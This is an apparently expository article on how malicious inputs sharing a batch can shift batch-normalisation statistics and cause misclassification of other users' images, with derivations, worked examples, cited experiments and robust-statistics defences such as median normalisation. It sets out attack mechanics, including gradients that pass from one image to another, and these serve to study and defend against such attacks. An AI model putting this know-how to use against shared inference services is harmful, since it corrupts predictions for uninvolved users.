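# Adversarial robustness of normalisation statistics in neural networks

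## What normalisation statistics are and who can influence them

A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a neural network so that they keep roughly the same centre and spread. A network processes an input, such as a photograph, in a sequence of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of features. In an image network, each feature, called a channel, is a grid of values, one for each position in the picture. One channel may respond to vertical edges and another to fur. If the values in a channel drift upwards or spread out, later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on. The normalisation layer corrects this by subtracting a centre and dividing by a scale. These two numbers, the normalisation statistics, are computed from data, so anyone who supplies part of that data can change them and may change the network's predictions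 as a result.

The best-known version is batch normalisation. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to speed up training. An image classifier that used it reached the same accuracy as the original model in a fourteenth of the training steps.

### The formula

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote batch normalisation and three of its relatives as a single calculation. Take one value, $x_i$, and let $S$ be the set of $m$ values over which the layer averages. The layer computes

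$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S}x_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S}(x_k-\mu)^2+c},\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each channel during training, so it can give the channel a different mean and standard deviation where that lowers its error.

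Suppose a channel has one value per input, and four inputs give 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so normalisation turns the 6 into about 1.41 before the learned scale and shift. If the first input had given 10 instead of 2, the mean would have been 6, and the fourth input's value would have become 0.

The layers differ mainly in the choice of $S$.

| Layer | Values in $S$ | Can other inputs change the result? |
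|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, at every position, in every input of the batch | Yes, unless the statistics are fixed |
| Layer normalisation | All channels and positions of one input | No |
| Instance normalisation | One channel, at every position of one input | No |
| Group normalisation | A group of channels, at every position of one input | No |
| Root-mean-square normalisation | As for layer normalisation, but with no mean subtracted | No |

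Root-mean-square normalisation, which is common in large language models, divides $x_i$ by $\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S}x_k^2+c}$ and usually has a learned scale but no shift. Language models typically apply both this and layer normalisation to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $S$ contains only that token's channels.

Wu and He designed group normalisation to work with small batches, from which a mean and variance are hard to estimate. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset. With 32 images per processor, batch normalisation was the most accurate, with an error of 23.6%, against 24.1% for group, 25.3% for layer and 28.4% for instance normalisation. With two images per processor, the error under batch normalisation rose to 34.7%, while group normalisation stayed at 24.1%. Batch normalisation is still widely used.

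### Batch statistics and stored statistics

During training, a batch-normalised network uses batch statistics, which are the mean and variance of the inputs it is processing together. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that the output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. They accepted this during training, but wanted each output of a finished model to depend only on its own input.

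For ordinary inference (the use of a trained model) the network therefore switches to stored statistics. Most implementations build these up as a running average, which they update after each training batch:

$$\mu_{\text{stored}}\leftarrow(1-a)\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+a\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and likewise for the variance. With the common setting $a=0.1$, the newest batch has a weight of 10% and a batch from twenty steps earlier about 1.2%. Once training ends the averages stay fixed. The layer then multiplies each value by $\gamma/\sigma$ and adds $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma$, the same two numbers for every user, and nothing in one person's input can affect another's result.

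Test-time adaptation removes that separation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a trained model adjusts itself to a stream of unlabelled inputs while in use, without access to the original training data. The simplest method recomputes the batch statistics and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. A popular extension, TENT, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions on the current batch more confident. According to *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026), re-estimating the statistics brings most of the gain from adaptation in networks with batch normalisation.

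An operator can also blend the two kinds of statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

with the same weights for the variance. The batch holds $n$ images, and $N$ sets how many images' worth of weight the stored value receives. At $N=0$ the layer uses batch statistics alone; as $N$ grows it approaches ordinary inference.

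### Why anyone recomputes the statistics

Stored statistics describe the training data and may not fit images taken in other conditions. Fog, for example, lowers contrast, which changes the mean and spread of the channels, so subtracting the stored mean no longer centres them. Schneider and colleagues proposed that much of the harm from such corruptions comes from this mismatch, in which case recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images should repair much of it.

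They tested the idea on ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the images correctly with stored statistics, and 50.7% with statistics recomputed over all images that shared a corruption and severity. Statistics from batches of only eight images, blended with the stored values, gave 48.6%. The full adaptation also cut the benchmark's own measure, error relative to that of an older network called AlexNet, from 76.7% to 62.2%. A ResNet-50 trained with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on other inputs, scored 72.4% on that measure, so using it instead would have given up most of the gain.

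Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached 60.28% with their own ResNet-50 at about the same time. They argued for the method partly on grounds of convenience, since services already group inputs into batches because graphics processors handle hundreds at once far more efficiently than one by one. They also tried computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reusing them for later ones, and performance dropped very little. The gain therefore comes mostly from matching the statistics to the kind of image rather than to the exact batch. Reuse would stop later users from affecting one another, but whoever contributed to the first batch would affect all of them.

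Newer experiments also found that recomputing the statistics at test time improves accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, recomputed them in batches of 200 for a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes. Accuracy rose by 12.17 percentage points on average over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and from 56.49% to 79.56% at the highest severity. The images and the network differ from those of 2020, so the figures do not measure progress since then. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the reverse experiment on systems in which one network, the teacher, guides the adaptation of another. Fixing the teacher's statistics at their training values lowered average accuracy by 5.4 to 11.1 points, depending on the adaptation method.

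Adaptation does not always help. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's study it did harm in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast that the unadapted model already handled well. Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.02% to 58.32% on ImageNet-v2, a new set of ordinary photographs, where the stored statistics still fitted. Schneider and colleagues found almost no benefit, or a small loss, in models that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) notes that batch statistics also become unreliable when inputs arrive singly or grouped by class. A long run of dog images, for example, moves the mean towards dogs even if the weather in the images varies. None of this requires an attacker, but it shows how readily the statistics follow the contents of the batch.

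### How contamination gets in

An attacker can influence a layer that uses batch statistics just by sending inputs. Suppose that a service classifies images in batches of 200 and that ten of them are malicious, meaning chosen by the attacker. The contamination fraction ε, the attacker's share of the data behind a statistic, is then 0.05. The ten images supply 5% of the values in every mean and variance of the first normalisation layer. This changes the layer's output for all 200 images, and the change spreads through the later layers. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that such inputs can force errors on benign images, the unaltered images of ordinary users. With 5% malicious inputs, over 92% of their attempts to impose a chosen label on a chosen ImageNet-C image succeeded. The weakness comes partly from averaging. Park, Hwang and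 colleagues (2024) stress in *MedBN* that one sufficiently extreme value can push a mean as far as the attacker likes, whereas the attacker can't do this to a median until about half the values are malicious, a threshold called the breakdown point.

When a network normalises with stored statistics, other inputs in the current batch don't affect a prediction, but earlier data still does. Anyone who contributes training images influences the running averages, as does anyone whose inputs reach a system that keeps updating them during use. In either case, the attack can harm people who never shared a batch with the attacker. The damage fades as new batches replace old ones, but becomes permanent if the operator freezes the averages before it has faded.

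Stored statistics can also be wrong without an attacker. Li Combeau and colleagues studied models given images from a series of domains, such as photographs and then paintings, and found that a network often misclassifies an image normalised with the statistics of another domain. Malicious training images alter both a network's learned weights and its averages, and experiments like this help to separate the two effects.

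Neither of these influences affects a layer that normalises each input separately, but an attacker may still control part of an input. Suppose a layer divides 64 values of size 1 by their root mean square, and an attacker makes one of them a thousand times larger. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 125, so the division shrinks the other 63 values to 0.008. In an image network with instance or group normalisation, a small patch that produces extreme features could suppress features elsewhere in the image in the same way. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) describes normalisation layers as a side channel through which separate parts of an image communicate. The harm is limited to that one input, and it matters most when the person who submits the input did not make all of it, as with a photograph of a street where somebody else has put up a sticker.

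### How this differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The usual formal definition caps the change to each pixel at a perturbation limit, $r$. A typical limit is 8/255 of the full brightness range.

The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error. The attacker resets any pixel that has moved further than $r$, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value and repeats the process. In *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) name this method and a quicker variant, the fast gradient sign method, as the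 popular attacks that fit the assumption of a bounded change.

An attack through batch statistics alters image A so that the network misclassifies another image, B, in the same batch, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack alters the misclassified image itself. Wu and colleagues still used projected gradient descent, but they measured the error on B and backpropagated it through the shared mean and variance to the pixels of A. Limiting the perturbation is less important in this attack because A need not resemble any original image. In most of their experiments A could be any valid image, and they imposed a limit only to model an attacker who must get past a human inspector.

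The attack also differs from data poisoning in the usual sense, which requires malicious examples in the training set, because it needs only unlabelled inputs to a trained model. Park and colleagues still call it data poisoning, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which stage an experiment concerns.

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each training step the developer runs an attack on the current network, usually projected gradient descent, and trains on the altered images with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of

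$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and the condition under the maximum keeps every pixel within $r$ of its original value. The resulting network tolerates small changes to the image it is classifying. Contaminated statistics leave the pixels of that image untouched and move its normalised features instead, possibly further than any change within $r$ could, so robustness to adversarial examples carries no guarantee of robustness here.

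## How a few inputs shift a batch mean and variance

Simple algebra gives the shift that malicious inputs cause in one channel's statistics, and the effect of that shift on the benign inputs in the same batch. Suppose the channel supplies $m$ values to the first normalisation layer of a network, and the attacker controls a share ε of them. If all images have the same size, ε is also the malicious share of the images. The attacker does not alter the benign images, and no earlier layer has mixed them with the malicious ones, so their values entering this layer are the same as they would be without an attack.

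### The contaminated mean and variance

Let $\mu_{\text{ben}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{ben}}$ be the mean and variance of the benign values, $\mu_{\text{mal}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{mal}}$ those of the malicious values, and $g=\mu_{\text{mal}}-\mu_{\text{ben}}$ the gap between the two means. The batch mean is their weighted average:

$$\mu=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{ben}}+\varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{mal}}=\mu_{\text{ben}}+\varepsilon g.$$

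The attack therefore moves the mean by the gap times the contamination fraction. Park and colleagues let the gap, and so the shift, grow without limit to prove that a mean has no protection against outliers.

The variance takes one more step. It is the average squared distance of the values from $\mu$, which now lies between the two groups, $\varepsilon g$ from the benign mean and $(1-\varepsilon)g$ from the malicious one. For any group, the average squared distance from a point equals the group's own variance plus the squared distance from the point to the group's mean. That gives $\sigma^2_{\text{ben}}+\varepsilon^2g^2$ for the benign values and $\sigma^2_{\text{mal}}+(1-\varepsilon)^2g^2$ for the malicious ones. Weighting each by its share of the batch gives

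$$\sigma^2=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma^2_{\text{ben}}+\varepsilon\,\sigma^2_{\text{mal}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,g^2.$$

The last term comes from the gap alone, so it is present even if the malicious values are all identical.

The attacker can also increase the variance far more easily than reduce it. The second and third terms of the formula cannot be negative, so the variance never falls below $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2_{\text{ben}}$. An attacker who controls a fifth of the batch and sets every malicious value to the benign mean lowers the standard deviation by about 11%, which enlarges the differences between benign outputs by about 12%. The formula sets no upper limit on the variance, and increasing it squeezes the benign outputs together.

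### A worked example

Take 200 values, of which 160 are benign with mean 0 and variance 1, and 40 are malicious and all equal to 5. Then ε is 0.2 and the gap is 5. The batch mean becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1. The variance becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0 + 0.16 × 25 = 4.8, so the standard deviation is 2.19. A benign value of 1, which the layer would have left at 1, becomes (1 − 1)/2.19 = 0. (A median of the same 200 values would move much less than the mean.)

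The change matters because many image networks replace negative values with zero straight after normalisation. Suppose the benign values follow a bell curve and the learned scale and shift are 1 and 0. Half of the benign values would normally be positive and pass to the next layer, but under the attack only those above 1 do, about 16%. If the attacker chose −5 instead, about 84% would pass. By choosing the sign, the attacker can switch a feature off in images that contain it or on in images that don't.

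Malicious inputs can distort the normalised values without moving the batch mean. If 20 of the malicious values are 5 and the other 20 are −5, the mean stays at 0, but the variance rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8. Normalisation then maps a benign value of 1 to 0.42 and a benign −1 to −0.42, so the channel carries less than half of its former contrast between benign images.

### Letting the malicious values grow

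The mean has no upper limit, but the layer's output does, because the standard deviation grows along with the gap. Let the 40 malicious values of the first example increase:

| Malicious value | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Benign −1 becomes | Benign 0 becomes | Benign 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.19 | −0.91 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 8.05 | −0.62 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
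| 100 | 20 | 40.01 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Once the gap is large, the mean is close to $\varepsilon g$ and the standard deviation close to $g\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. Any fixed benign value is negligible next to them, so its output tends to

$$-\frac{\varepsilon g}{g\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

which is −0.5 when ε is 0.2. Large negative malicious values would send the benign outputs to +0.5 instead. The limit is about 0.23 for ten malicious values in 200, and 0.07 for a single one.

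Park and colleagues' theorem about the mean is correct, but it describes the statistic, not what later layers receive. The benign values that reach those layers are never enormous but are nearly all the same, so the channel loses the information that distinguished one benign image from another. The fewer malicious values there are, the more extreme they must be to have this effect. To double the standard deviation in the example, an attacker with 40 values must place them about 4.5 benign standard deviations from the benign mean. Ten values would have to be 8 standard deviations away, and a single value about 25.

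### How one input's gradient reaches another

An attacker with access to the network doesn't have to guess which activations to aim for. The normalised value of a benign target, before the learned scale and shift, is $z_t=(x_t-\mu)/\sigma$. If a malicious value $x_i$ rises by a small amount $h$, the mean rises by $h/m$ and the standard deviation changes by $z_ih/m$, where $z_i$ is the malicious value's own normalised value. Putting both changes into $z_t$ gives

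$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{1}{m\sigma}\,(1+z_t z_i).$$

The 1 in the bracket is the effect through the mean, and the product $z_tz_i$ is the effect through the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues derive the same quantity in an appendix, but their final line has a minus sign where direct calculation gives a plus. The error should not affect their experiments, since deep-learning software normally computes such gradients automatically.

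In the worked example, raising all 40 malicious values from 5 lowers the output of a benign 1 at a rate of about 0.09 per unit. The output of a benign 0 falls at only 0.015 per unit because it is already close to its limit of −0.5. The output of a benign −1 is below that limit and rises at 0.06 per unit. An attacker who wants to push a particular image's output in one direction may therefore do better with a moderate malicious value than a huge one.

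A single malicious value has little effect because its influence on the batch mean and variance is scaled by $1/m$. With one value per input and 200 inputs, $m = 200$, so changing a benign input's own value affects its output roughly 200 times as much as making the same change to another input's value. The attacker compensates by changing many inputs at once, and many channels in each.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, write out the whole path from a malicious image's pixels to the error on another image. For one channel, with one value per image and one target, it is

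$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}_t}{\partial\delta_i}=\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}_t}{\partial z_t}\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial\mu}\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial\sigma^2}\frac{\partial\sigma^2}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\delta_i}.$$

From right to left, a change $\delta_i$ to the malicious image's pixels alters that image's activation, which alters the shared mean and variance, which in turn alter the target's normalised value and therefore its loss. If the layer used stored statistics, both products in the bracket would be zero and the attacker would have no gradient to use. With several channels and layers, the software sums the contributions from all the paths.

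Nguyen and Nguyen wanted the network to misclassify only the images that carry a chosen visual trigger, while leaving predictions on the rest almost unchanged. The gradients for these two aims conflicted in 99.9% of their optimisation steps. The formulas suggest that one reason is that every benign value within a channel goes through the same subtraction and division, so an attacker cannot shift the target's features at this layer without also shifting the other benign images' features. The attack can still single out an image because images differ in which channels their predictions depend on and in how close they are to being misclassified.

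### What changes with depth

The calculation so far assumes clean benign values, which no longer exist after the first contaminated layer. The attacker still supplies only a fifth of the images, but the other four fifths now have altered features too, so $\mu_{\text{ben}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{ben}}$ in the second layer's formula describe altered values. Even an estimator that completely ignored the malicious images at that layer would recover the centre and spread of these altered values, which may differ from those of an unattacked batch.

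A clean second normalisation can undo some of the damage. If the first layer moved every benign value in every channel by a constant, and the next layer took only weighted sums, the sums would also move by a constant, which the second normalisation would subtract. It would also correct the scale if every channel shrank by the same factor. But the attack usually affects channels unequally. Suppose the next layer adds two independent channels of equal variance, and only one is attacked as in the worked example. That channel's benign variance falls from 1 to 1/4.8, or 0.21, so its share of the variance of the sum drops from 50% to 17%, and rescaling the sum can't restore it. Setting negative values to zero between the layers loses more information, because benign images that had different values before may all have the value zero afterwards.

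Malicious images can also become more extreme as they pass through the network. Normalisation alone does not prevent this, because it shifts and scales malicious and benign images alike, so a gap of five benign standard deviations stays at five. The next layer's weighted sums can then combine many small gaps into a large one. Suppose the malicious images differ from the benign ones by only half a standard deviation in each of 64 channels, always in the direction that the next layer's weights favour. If the benign values vary independently and the weights are equal, the gap in the sum is 32 and the benign standard deviation is 8, so the malicious images are now four standard deviations from the benign mean.

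Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 26-layer image classifier. In two-dimensional plots of its features, malicious images lay close to benign images in the early layers but separated from them in deeper layers. Such plots can distort distances, so they are better evidence that the groups separated than of how far apart they were. Wu and colleagues likewise found that their attack changed the statistics mostly in the later layers.

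Wu and colleagues first suggested that networks with more batch normalisation layers are easier to attack, then restricted the claim to attacks with enough malicious inputs. Of three architectures they tested on small corrupted images, the one with the fewest batch normalisation layers was the easiest to attack with 5% malicious inputs and the hardest with 20%. The three also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of normalisation layers.

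Errors in the statistics can also build up without an attacker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, trained a 20-layer network on as few as 32 images from a set of 10,000 handwritten digits, then tested it on the full set. For each normalisation layer, they compared the stored standard deviations with those the test images produced. The mismatch tended to be larger in deeper layers and grew as the training sample shrank. With 32 training images, the test error was 73.02%, compared with 57.73% for the same network without batch normalisation.

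When Huang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation in every other layer, the mismatch was smaller and roughly equal at all depths. Group normalisation works the same way in training and in use, which they say keeps the next layer's inputs close to those it was trained on. They also multiplied some of the stored means and variances in the first six blocks of a ResNet-50 by random factors. Accuracy fell sharply as the factors grew more extreme, but fell much less in versions where one layer in each block normalised every input separately.

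These experiments support the idea that an early error disturbs later layers, but the error would build up less simply under the attack described here. A layer that uses stored statistics keeps subtracting its old mean after its input changes, whereas a layer that uses batch statistics recomputes them from the changed input. It therefore subtracts any common shift, along with any new error the malicious values introduce.

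### Running averages

An operator can reduce the effect of a single batch by averaging the statistics over time. In experiments, Park and colleagues used a running average with a momentum of 0.8, so the old mean and variance keep 80% of the weight and the new batch gets 20%. Papers differ on the convention, and the update factor of 0.9 in Huang and colleagues' experiments is the weight on the new batch. Old batches therefore lose their influence almost at once, whereas they would lose it slowly with a momentum of 0.9 in Park and colleagues' notation.

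Suppose the stored mean and variance are 0 and 1 when the batch from the worked example arrives. The stored mean moves to 0.2 and the variance to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 1.76. A benign value of 1 now becomes 0.60, a smaller shift than under batch statistics alone, which would make it 0, but the effect lasts longer. Each clean batch multiplies the remaining error in the mean and variance by 0.8, which halves it in about three batches. After ten clean batches, the mean is off by 0.02 and a benign value of 1 becomes 0.94.

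Under a constant attack, the same arithmetic moves the stored statistics a fraction $1-0.8^k$ of the full distance after $k$ contaminated batches in a row, which is 20% after one batch, 67% after five and 89% after ten. After ten batches, the mean is 0.89, the variance is 4.39, and a benign input of 1 is normalised to 0.05, almost as bad as with no averaging. A higher momentum would slow the attack but would equally slow adaptation to real fog, which also needs ten batches to move the averages 89% of the way.

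Averaging protects less well against extreme values. If the 40 malicious values are 100 instead of 5, the batch variance is about 1,600, and even a 20% weight raises the stored variance to 321. After ten clean batches it is still 35, so differences between benign images are a sixth of their proper size. Bringing the variance within 0.1 of its clean value takes 37 clean batches, compared with ten when the malicious values are 5. As the malicious values grow without limit, the benign outputs in the attacked batch still all tend to the same number, though it is −0.22 instead of −0.5.

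Wu and colleagues analysed a related defence that blends batch statistics with fixed stored statistics. When the two sets are similar, the gradient from one input to another shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight on the batch statistics. Because the stored statistics stay fixed, the effect of a constant attack does not accumulate from batch to batch.

Park and colleagues' measurements only partly match the build-up calculation. They attacked a classifier that used running averages, with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. The error on benign images was 21.65% when they attacked one batch after a run of clean ones, and 28.79% when they attacked every batch. But the success rate of targeted attacks didn't rise with constant attacks. It was 18.18% for one attacked batch and 16.13% when they attacked every batch. This may be because each batch had its own target, so shifting the statistics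 to mislabel one image would not necessarily help to mislabel the next. The 89% figure assumes that the attacker pushes in the same direction every time.

Processing inputs one at a time does not prevent an attack if the averages carry over between inputs. Maharana and colleagues describe a method called MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each test input and then refines them with a moving average over earlier inputs, so an attacker's image can still affect the statistics used for the next person's image.

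### What limits the attacker

An attacker controls a malicious activation only through the input pixels, which must lie between 0 and 1, so its range is narrower than the formulas allow. The first layer of an image network usually takes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so the largest value it can produce is the sum of its positive weights plus a constant. A perturbation limit narrows the range further. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 10 and no pixel may change by more than 8/255, the output can't change by more than about 0.31. Larger changes must then come from later layers, where the trained weights determine how large they can be.

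The attacker also cannot set each channel separately, because the same pixels feed all of them. An image that produces an extreme value in a channel that detects vertical edges at one location may be unable to produce one in a channel that detects smooth surfaces there. A channel-by-channel calculation therefore gives the worst case for each channel, but there may be no real image that reaches all of them at once.

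Shifting a feature does not always change the prediction. A tiny shift may change the label of an image that the network only just classifies correctly, but an image far from any class boundary may keep its label after a large shift. The number of each kind in a batch depends on the trained network and the data, so finding an attack's success rate requires experiments.

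## What a median guarantees for a single channel

The median is the middle value of a sorted list. It depends on how many malicious values lie on each side of it, and hardly at all on how large they are. Park and colleagues used this property in a defence called median batch normalisation (MedBN), which subtracts each channel's median instead of its mean. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay useful when some of the data are wrong, measures this protection by the breakdown point and the maximum bias, which is the largest error an attacker can cause at a contamination fraction below the breakdown point.

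### Breakdown point and maximum bias

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share $k/n$ of values that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, and its simpler finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows, because replacing one value is enough. The median's is 1/2, so an adversary would have to replace 100 of 200 values to push their median arbitrarily far.

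Some papers define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted values that an estimate withstands, instead of the smallest share that breaks it. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) uses this definition, which gives the mean a breakdown point of exactly 0 and the median of ten values 0.4 instead of 0.5. (This Park is not the first author of MedBN.) The two conventions agree for large samples.

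*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines maximum bias as the greatest distance between the estimate on clean data and the estimate on any contaminated version of it. The breakdown point is the lowest contamination fraction at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. The results depend on whether the attacker can only add values or can also remove clean ones of their choice. In a shared batch, the attacker supplies a fraction ε of the images but doesn't choose which benign images other people send, so the figures below assume that the attacker only adds values.

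The table compares the median with the standard deviation and with five alternatives to one or the other. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives that share as its breakdown point. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the averages of all pairs of values. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Only a quarter of the values lie above the upper quartile, so an attacker who controls more than a quarter of the data can move it anywhere. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. According to *Confidence intervals for median absolute deviations* (2019), Gauss had considered it by 1816 and Hampel rediscovered it in 1968.

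| Estimate | Breakdown point (large samples) | Precision on clean Gaussian data | Worst error from outliers at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centre** | | | |
| Mean | 0 | 100% | No limit |
| Trimmed mean, 25% cut from each end | 0.25 | 84% | 0.37 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 0.29 | 95% | 0.55 |
| Median | 0.5 | 64% | 0.32 |
| **Scale** | | | |
| Standard deviation (or variance) | 0 | 100% | No limit |
| Interquartile range ÷ 1.349 | 0.25 | 37% | 1.50 times too large |
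| MAD × 1.4826 | 0.5 | 37% | 1.38 times too large |

Errors in the centre are measured in standard deviations of the benign data. The factors 1.349 and 1.4826 make the two robust scales equal the standard deviation on clean Gaussian data.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is almost as precise as the mean, but at ε = 0.2 an attacker can move it further than they can move the median. It is also slow to compute naively, because that requires averaging every pair of values. A layer that averages over 200 images with 16 × 16 positions each has 51,200 values per channel, which make about 1.3 billion pairs.

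### The price on clean data

The precision column shows the fraction of the data that the mean or standard deviation would need to match the precision of the robust estimate. *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1993) gives this fraction as 2/π for the median, so the median of 200 clean Gaussian values is about as precise as the mean of 127. The MAD of 200 such values is about as precise as the standard deviation of 73.

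This random error matters most in small batches and in late layers, where each channel has few positions. With 51,200 independent values, the median's typical error would be about 0.006 standard deviations. Neighbouring positions in an image give similar values, so the real error is larger, but it still shrinks as the batch grows. Larger batches do not reduce the error caused by skew, which is discussed at the end of this section.

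### The theorem behind MedBN

Park and colleagues consider $n$ numbers, of which an attacker controls $m$. They prove that the attacker can move the mean without limit even when $m = 1$, because the shift $\varepsilon g$ grows with the gap $g$.

The second statement is that the median stays within a finite distance of the benign median as long as $m$ is less than $n/2$. If the median were above every benign value, more than half of the batch would be below it, so it could not be the middle value. It cannot be below every benign value for the same reason. The median therefore lies between the smallest and largest benign values, even if it is itself a malicious value.

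This guarantee is weak because the benign values may cover a wide range. For 160 values drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the range is typically a little over 5. The theorem doesn't rule out an error of that size, which would be ruinous. It also gives the same guarantee whether the attacker controls one image out of 200 or 99.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) proposes a stricter test, which counts how many outliers a dataset can contain before the estimate becomes less accurate. One way to apply it here is to find how many malicious values would shift the median by as much as its ordinary random error. For 200 Gaussian values, the number is about 13, far fewer than 100. It grows only with the square root of the sample size, so for 51,200 independent values it is about 226, or less than half a percent.

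### How far the median really moves

A better bound requires an assumption about the benign values. In the example of 160 benign Gaussian values and 40 malicious ones, the attacker shifts the median most by putting all 40 on the same side of the benign centre. If they all lie above it, the median falls near the 100th-lowest benign value instead of the 80th, which moves it from the 50th to the 62.5th percentile of the benign values.

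In general, if $b$ is the new median in benign standard deviations and $\Phi(b)$ the share of a standard Gaussian below $b$, then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

At ε = 0.2 this gives 0.319. The shift also changes how many benign values stay positive and so reach the next layer. The last column shows this effect for a learned scale of 1 and a learned shift of 0.

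| Contamination fraction ε | Maximum shift of the median | Benign values that stay positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.319 | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.967 | 17% |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2% |

With a median, an attacker needs to control about 40% of the batch to cut the positive share to 16%, whereas 40 malicious values of 5 were enough with a mean.

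In large Gaussian samples, no estimate that shifts with the data can guarantee a smaller error than this. Huber proved the result in 1964, and Loh sets out the argument. The attacker leaves the left half of the data unchanged and adds just enough values on the right to make the whole distribution symmetric about $b$. A mirror-image attack makes it symmetric about $-b$. The two contaminated distributions have the same shape and lie $2b$ apart, so the estimates for them must also differ by $2b$. The true centre is 0 in both cases, so at least one estimate is wrong by $b$ or more.

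The attacker doesn't need extreme values to reach this limit. Forty values of 0.5, which are well inside the benign range, move the median by the full 0.319 but the mean by only 0.1. The median moves further than the mean whenever the 40 identical values lie between about 0.32 and 1.6 benign standard deviations above the centre. A median therefore protects against large outliers but is more sensitive than the mean to small, consistent shifts. This could matter in the early layers, where Park and colleagues saw malicious images close to benign ones.

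### The scale is still open to attack

The theorem covers only the centre. For the scale, Park and colleagues keep an average of squares and only measure the distances from the median $\eta$ instead of the mean $\mu$:

$$\rho^2=\frac1m\sum_{k\in S}(x_k-\eta)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-\eta)^2.$$

Here $m$ is again the number of values in the channel. The last term can't be negative, so $\rho$ is never smaller than the ordinary standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same values. In the 160/40 example, the variance is 4.8, the mean is 1 and the median is 0.319, so $\rho^2$ is 5.26 and $\rho$ is 2.29. A benign value of 1 becomes (1 − 0.319)/2.29 = 0.30.

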